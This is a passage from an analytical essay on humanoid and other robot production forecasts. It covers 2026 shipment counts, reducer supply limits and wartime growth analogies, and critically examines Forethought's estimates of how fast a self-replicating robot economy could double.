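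Rintamaki argued that developers could increase several kinds of training data more than a hundredfold within the year, starting from the 900 hours of first-person video that the humanoid maker 1X had used. By September, Figure's Index was collecting a hundred times that amount, 90,000 hours, every two days. The data grew even faster than Rintamaki predicted, but this did not make robots generally reliable within the year.

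The creator of the Robot Olympics, a set of difficult household challenges, expected tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots did them within months using cameras alone. "I wildly underestimated what's possible", he says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. However, Rivière and Denain note that the robots' success rate averaged around 52% across the Olympic tasks.

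Of these two forecasts, the one for when a robot would first do something was too late, and the one for when robots would do most things reliably was too early. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is unsurprising because a first success is far from 99% reliability.

Playground's projections can be tested more precisely because they are for a specific benchmark and date. By November 2027, the best system should finish about a quarter of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks if the two-year trend holds, or about nine in ten if the recent trend holds.

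Claims of general ability need to be tested on many tasks. Twenty-nine successes in a row are enough to show that a robot is over 90% reliable at one task, but that task may be unusually easy. An outside tester could draw 300 household chores at random from a long list and give the robot one try at each, in a home it has never entered. A robot that completed 270 of them would have a general reliability of 90%, give or take about three points.

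## From one working robot to mass production

A company can copy a good policy to a million robots in a day, but someone has to build the robots first. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated how fast production could grow if human managers, engineers and factory workers ran the expansion. They mostly set aside the possibility that robots would help build more robots, or that a very capable AI would direct the work.

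### How many robots factories make now

| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

If these trends continued to 2031, the world would have about 75 million humanoids and 24 million four-legged robots. Denain and Rivière put little weight on the humanoid figure, because going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand is much easier than from 500,000 to a million. They trust the four-legged trend more. Buyers use those robots for inspection and security, and Chinese makers sell basic models for about $1,600, over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges.

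### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Humanoid production has so far roughly kept to a trend of doubling every six months, which would bring it to 64,000 in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. About 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), bringing the total to over 38,000. Reaching 64,000 would take about 26,000 more in the last quarter. If the last quarter only matches the third, the year will end at about 54,000, a doubling time of just under seven months.

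Denain and Rivière estimate production, which is slightly different from what Counterpoint Research measures. Its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives installations for 2025, while its forecast for 2026 is for shipments. The change of term probably matters little, because the forecast of 50,000 shipments, a rise of 210%, implies about 16,100 shipments in 2025, close to the 16,000 installations reported.

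The definition of a humanoid may matter more. Some makers in these counts also sell two-armed robots on wheels, and other counts vary widely. For 2025, Fortune (2026) reports over 13,000 from the research firm Omdia, while CGTN (2026) reports about 18,000 from IDC, another research firm. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers.

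The counts are more consistent on growth. TechNode (2026) reports a rise from 5,100 to 19,100 between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, so its count doubled about every six months. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that IDC's count rose by 432% to nearly 25,000, doubling every five months.

Humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half. Based on Counterpoint's market shares, roughly half of the increase came from the Chinese maker UBTECH, which went from under 500 robots a quarter to about 3,200. AgiBot, the market leader, shipped slightly fewer than before. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) links UBTECH's growth to a new series of robots that interact with visitors.

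### Research, display and productive work

According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or producing training data. Another 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 robots. Many of those were probably not doing productive work, since a Counterpoint analyst quoted by Infox.ru describes industrial and warehouse use as still mostly experimental.

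The service category includes robots that greet visitors, but also some that do useful work in unstaffed pharmacies. A pharmacy project by the robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan has moved from a pilot to regular operation.

IDC (2026) found an even larger share of display and research, with over 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. TechNode put over 70% of shipments in "industrial and commercial applications", but this may include many of the same robots, because a theme park that pays for a dancing robot is also a commercial customer.

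Two orders show how using humanoids for display differs from using them for work. AgiBot may have close to 1,000 humanoids in China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. The warehouse operator GXO plans to use up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years, but only if trials that begin in 2027 meet targets for productivity and safety, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

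In January 2026, Counterpoint forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72% of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics accounted for 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple. Robots can do some of that work, but mostly slowly and with too many errors. Until they get faster and more accurate, sales will depend on audiences, research budgets and companies that buy robots to record training data.

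IDC expects shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030. Starting from 54,000 in 2026, shipments would double every 15 months, which is less than half the recent pace.

### How long factories take

If robots became good enough for most manual jobs and demand was almost unlimited, manufacturers would first need new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of the fastest on record, went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière assume that a new factory would take six to nine months at best in China, where 10 to 12 is more usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. American firms could save time by converting car plants. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert one in Louisville to electric vehicles.

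Denain and Rivière based their estimate of the factory space humanoids need on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year. They assumed that it would reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, the area of 20 of Tesla's Texas factories. Building that space would take about 40,000 workers, and running it would take 40,000 to 120,000. If the workers running it each put in 2,000 hours a year, each robot would take only 8 to 24 hours of factory labour.

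A newer plant would produce a similar number of robots per square foot. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a 14,000-square-metre factory that opened in Liuzhou, China, in September. Its target is over 10,000 robots a year, or 0.07 per square foot. The line should finish a robot every ten minutes, so 10,000 robots would take about 208 eight-hour shifts. UBTECH had tested that pace mainly in simulation, and it is unclear whether the company has orders for that many robots.

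### The shortage of reducers

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Reducers, the precision gears at the joints, are the main exception. Dividing world output by the number in each robot gives the most humanoids that current supply could support:

| Reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Most humanoids per year |
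|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | about 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

If every reducer went to humanoids, manufacturers could therefore build at most about 500,000 a year, roughly nine times the likely total for 2026. The practical limit is lower because industrial arms and other machines also need reducers. Torque sensors and precise encoders would run out next, at about 1.25 million robots.

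Better hands could reduce the number of robots that can be built. Denain and Rivière's figures assume a fairly cheap robot with simple hands, whereas Tesla's current Optimus has around 50 actuators in each hand. If such hands tripled the number of strain wave gears per robot, current gear output would be enough for only about 330,000 robots. Fingers also need much smaller gears than other joints, and existing factories may not be able to make enough of them.

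On the other hand, suppliers can expand. Reducers need micrometre tolerances, but not the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chip making. Chinese firms are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. If demand surges, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

### What a surge in demand could achieve by 2030

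Wartime production gives some idea of how fast output can grow when money is not a constraint. American fighter plane output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. For Soviet tanks, the yearly growth factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high in wartime as before.

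They apply this to a surge that begins at the end of 2027. By then they expect humanoid production of about 200,000 a year, with a doubling time that has slowed to nine months, or growth of 2.5 times a year. The surge raises that to between 3.5 and 5.5 times a year. Three years of such growth gives

200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million to 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million

humanoids a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million. The starting point looks reasonable. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were already running at 64,000 a year, so a doubling every ten months would be enough to reach it.

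The choice of cases matters a lot because small differences compound over three years. The range excludes American synthetic rubber, whose multiplier rose by a factor of more than four, and the small racing-style drones used in Ukraine, whose multiplier rose by a factor of only 1.2.

Denain and Rivière's final estimates for humanoids are lower, because much of 2028 would go on building factories and expanding the supply of reducers. They are yearly rates at the end of 2030:

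| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

Even 10 million humanoids a year would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. This forecast covers how many factories could make if the demand existed, not whether robots will be useful enough by the end of 2027 to create it.

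### How prices fall as production grows

On an experience curve, each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit costs by the same percentage. If C(n) is the cost of a unit after n units,

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), and the cost halves after k = 1/b doublings. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, collects estimates of k for several sectors. The last column converts them into percentages.

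| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |
| Hardware industries | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% |
| Other, mostly electrical, industries | 2 to 5 | 13% to 29% |
| The whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Energy industries | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |

The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish the data behind it, so it deserves little weight.

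Sales figures give a rough check on humanoids. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026) puts 2025 sales revenue at over $500 million, or about $31,000 for each of the 16,000 robots. IDC's figures, $440 million and 18,000 robots, give about $24,000. The gap between these averages is about as large as the drop the economy-wide curve predicts when production doubles.

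AgiBot's own figures show little change in its revenue per robot. Its revenue was 1.05 billion yuan in 2025 and close to 2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Dividing by about 5,200 robots in 2025 and 9,700 in the first half of 2026 gives roughly 200,000 yuan ($30,000) per robot in both periods. Cumulative shipments nearly tripled between the end of 2025 and the end of June 2026, so under the economy-wide curve the figure would have fallen by about 30%.

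That is weak evidence against falling costs. Revenue includes software and services, AgiBot may have kept the savings as profit, and the mix of robots it sells changes. Only a quarter of the humanoids it shipped in 2025 were full size. Prices for the cheapest humanoids are also hard to compare with those of working robots. Bumi, made by the Chinese company Noetix, costs less than $1,600, but it was designed for companionship and entertainment rather than work. A useful price series would have to follow robots of the same strength, reliability and working life, and none of these sources provides one.

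The uncertainty greatly affects forecasts. Suppose the average humanoid costs $31,000 after 70,000 units, roughly the cumulative total at the end of 2026. If costs halve with every doubling of cumulative production, they will reach $10,000 after about 220,000 units. If they halve with every three doublings, they will reach $10,000 after about 2.1 million units.

### How fast robots could make more robots

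Denain and Rivière's forecasts stop before robots do much of the manufacturing. In an essay that starts at that point, Forethought asks how quickly the world's stock of robots could double if AI could do all the thinking and control machines as well as people control their bodies, but physical technology was the same as today. Forethought counts factories and other machines as robots. Together, the robots would have to be able to make everything they needed, but no single robot would have to copy itself.

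This doubling time is for the stock of machines, whereas Denain and Rivière's is for yearly production. Humanoid production can double every six months while it is tiny, because manufacturers get motors, steel and workers from the rest of the economy. A self-sufficient robot economy would have to double its supply of all of these too.

Forethought's preferred method divides the value of physical capital by the value it produces in a year. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. (The essay prints billions, which must be a slip.) If all of that value took the form of new machines and factories, replacing the original capital would take

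5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

If the new machines also started producing immediately, growth would compound, and the doubling time would be ln 2 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years.

The essay keeps the simpler estimate of a two-year doubling time, then adjusts it. Complex factories can take more than a year to build, and labour accounts for about half the cost of production. But automated factories could run day and night, which Forethought thinks would more than make up for the cost of labour. It also expects superhuman AI managers to raise productivity by a factor of two to four. That shortens the doubling time to about six months to a year.

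The other method asks how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock does three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes that good AI direction makes each hour twice as productive, so the robot does $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

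But $100,000 covers only a small part of the cost of the factory. If a factory lasts ten years, each year's robots normally pay for a tenth of it. A robot population that doubles every year has to pay for a whole new factory within the year, so its factory costs are ten times as high. If s is the share of a robot's cost that goes on factories and machinery, and T is the doubling time in years, then in thousands of dollars

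240T = 100(1 − s) + 100s × (10/T)

The left side is what a robot earns in T years, and the right side is the cost of a new robot and its share of the factory. If s is 30%, T is about 1.3 years. Even if s is 100%, T is about two years. Forethought similarly estimates one to two years, then lowers this to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's current cost.

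The two methods give similar results partly because they share assumptions, such as large gains from AI management. Forethought calls the essay a rough research note and trusts the humanoid method less. The essay's conclusion is "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

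### What falling costs would do to the growth rate

If robots and factories become cheaper as production grows, the same income buys more of them, so the stock doubles faster. When costs halve, the growth rate doubles. Forethought expects costs to halve after every one to five doublings of the stock.

Let x be the stock relative to its starting level, g the initial growth rate and k the number of doublings that halve the cost. Then

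dx/dt = g × x^(1 + 1/k)

and the solution is

x(t) = (1 − gt/k)^(−k)

The bracket reaches zero at t = k/g, and at that moment the stock becomes infinite. An initial doubling time of one year means that g = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so with k = 3 it happens after 3/0.69 ≈ 4.3 years:

| Years from the start | Stock, relative to the start | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2.2 | 8 | 6 months |
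| 3.2 | 64 | 3 months |
| 3.9 | 1,000 | 5 weeks |
| 4.28 | 1,000,000 | 4 days |

The date is sensitive to both k and the initial doubling time. It comes after 1.4 years if k is 1 and after 7.2 years if k is 5, and an initial doubling time of two years would double all of these figures. If costs fell in steps, halving after every third doubling, the date would come after six years, because each set of three doublings would take half as long as the one before (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …).

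No physical stock can become infinite, so some assumption in the model must fail first. The useful question is how far growth can get before then.

### What would stop it earlier

Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly make up to 10 million robots in a year by the end of 2030. In the model, the number of robots grows 1,000-fold in 3.9 years, so 10 million would become 10 billion, more than one for each person alive. The 70 kg humanoid from the earlier battery example uses 560 watts. Ten billion of them running continuously would use 5.6 terawatts, while the whole world now generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. The robots would have to more than double the world's electricity supply within a few years to power themselves, before counting what the factories use.

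Materials could run short sooner, because building more robots requires every material at once. If each robot contained 3 kg of copper, 10 billion robots would need 30 million tonnes, more than the world's mines produce in a year. The motors, power lines and factories supporting them would need far more. Robots could dig new mines, but they would have to find the ore, sink the shafts and build the smelters before they could produce any copper.

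Forethought expects energy to set the final limit. It calculates that 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run 10¹⁴ humanoids at 100 watts each, a billion times as many as people had built when its essay appeared. That limit is very generous, because solar panels that convert a fifth of sunlight into electricity would have to cover a quarter of the planet's surface, nearly as much as all its land. Each robot would have about 1.5 square metres of land. People would object to losing farms, forests and cities long before the number of robots got that high.

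Demand would also weaken. The humanoid method values each robot's work at $240,000 a year, based on today's wages. Billions of robots competing for the same jobs would lower that value. If a robot's work were worth $24,000 a year and its cost had not changed, it would take ten times as long to pay for itself. Falling costs would offset part of this, so growth depends on whether costs fall faster than the value of the work. In Denain and Rivière's wartime cases, output of military equipment dropped sharply as soon as demand disappeared.

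Construction time limits growth even when everything is cheap and buyers want more. Suppose new capacity takes L years to come into use. If existing machines can produce a fraction a of their own value each year, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

With a lead time of nine months, the best case for a Chinese factory, the doubling times become much longer:

| Cost of new capacity, relative to the start | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a nine-month delay |
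|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 17 months |
| 1/10 | 5 weeks | about 5 months |
| 1/100 | 4 days | about 2 months |

A hundredfold fall in cost would therefore speed up growth only about eightfold unless construction also became faster. Robots could probably build factories faster than people do. But a five-month doubling time would already require building new factories within weeks, and Forethought says this would be very expensive and probably need significant advances in technology.

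### Objections to the one-year estimate

The manufacturing figures leave out much of the capital that manufacturing depends on. Value added excludes the materials and electricity that factories buy, and the mines and power stations that supply them need capital too. If the full supply chain needed $4 of capital for each dollar of value it added, doubling would take four years instead of two. With Forethought's productivity gains, it would take one to two years.

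Forethought answers doubts about the speed of growth partly by pointing out that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. But their makers could take workers, steel and electricity from the rest of the economy, so the examples show that production of a popular product can grow that fast, not that the supply of everything needed to make it can.

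Wear could also slow growth considerably. At the prices and lifetimes in the earlier section on hardware, a robot that made 10,000 grasps a day with a $16,000 hand would wear out about $195,000 worth of hands a year. That would leave $45,000 of its $240,000 a year, so the robot would take over two years to pay for itself instead of five months. With a $6,500 hand that lasted a million grasps, it would take less than six months.

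Another objection is that building a self-sufficient economy from nothing would be slow. Forethought answers that people would still be helping and owners could convert existing factories, so the hardest construction could wait until robot technology had improved. This is a good reply for the first few doublings, and Ford's conversion of its Louisville plant supports it. The reply is weaker once robots have taken over most of the suitable factories.

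The essay also suggests that physical output could rise about tenfold before robots take over the work. AI could direct human workers through phones and sensors, which might double each worker's output. Better management might triple the output of firms, and people who lost office jobs might double the manual workforce. If this worked, makers of reducers could expand much faster than Denain and Rivière assume. But the tripling estimate is based on the gap between top firms and average ones, and some of that gap probably reflects better equipment, products or locations, which advice from an AI can't supply.

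Forethought concedes that one slow input could hold back all the others. If 90% of the cost of a robot economy fell to a hundredth of its starting level and the other 10% stayed the same, total cost would drop only to about 11% of its starting level. The growth rate would rise about ninefold instead of a hundredfold. Advanced chips might be one such slow input, unless robots could work with simpler ones.

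Forethought cites animals as evidence that very fast growth is eventually possible. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. They show that matter can copy itself quickly. But flies and rats eat food that already contains most of the complex molecules they need, whereas a robot economy has to turn ore and sand into motors and chips.

Finally, the estimate assumes that machines do all the physical work. If people still had to do a tenth of it, output per worker could rise at most tenfold, however many robots there were. At UBTECH's Liuzhou factory, an early example of partial automation, wheeled robots unload pallets, pick parts and restock the assembly stations, and automated stations drive more than 2,000 screws and other fasteners into each humanoid.
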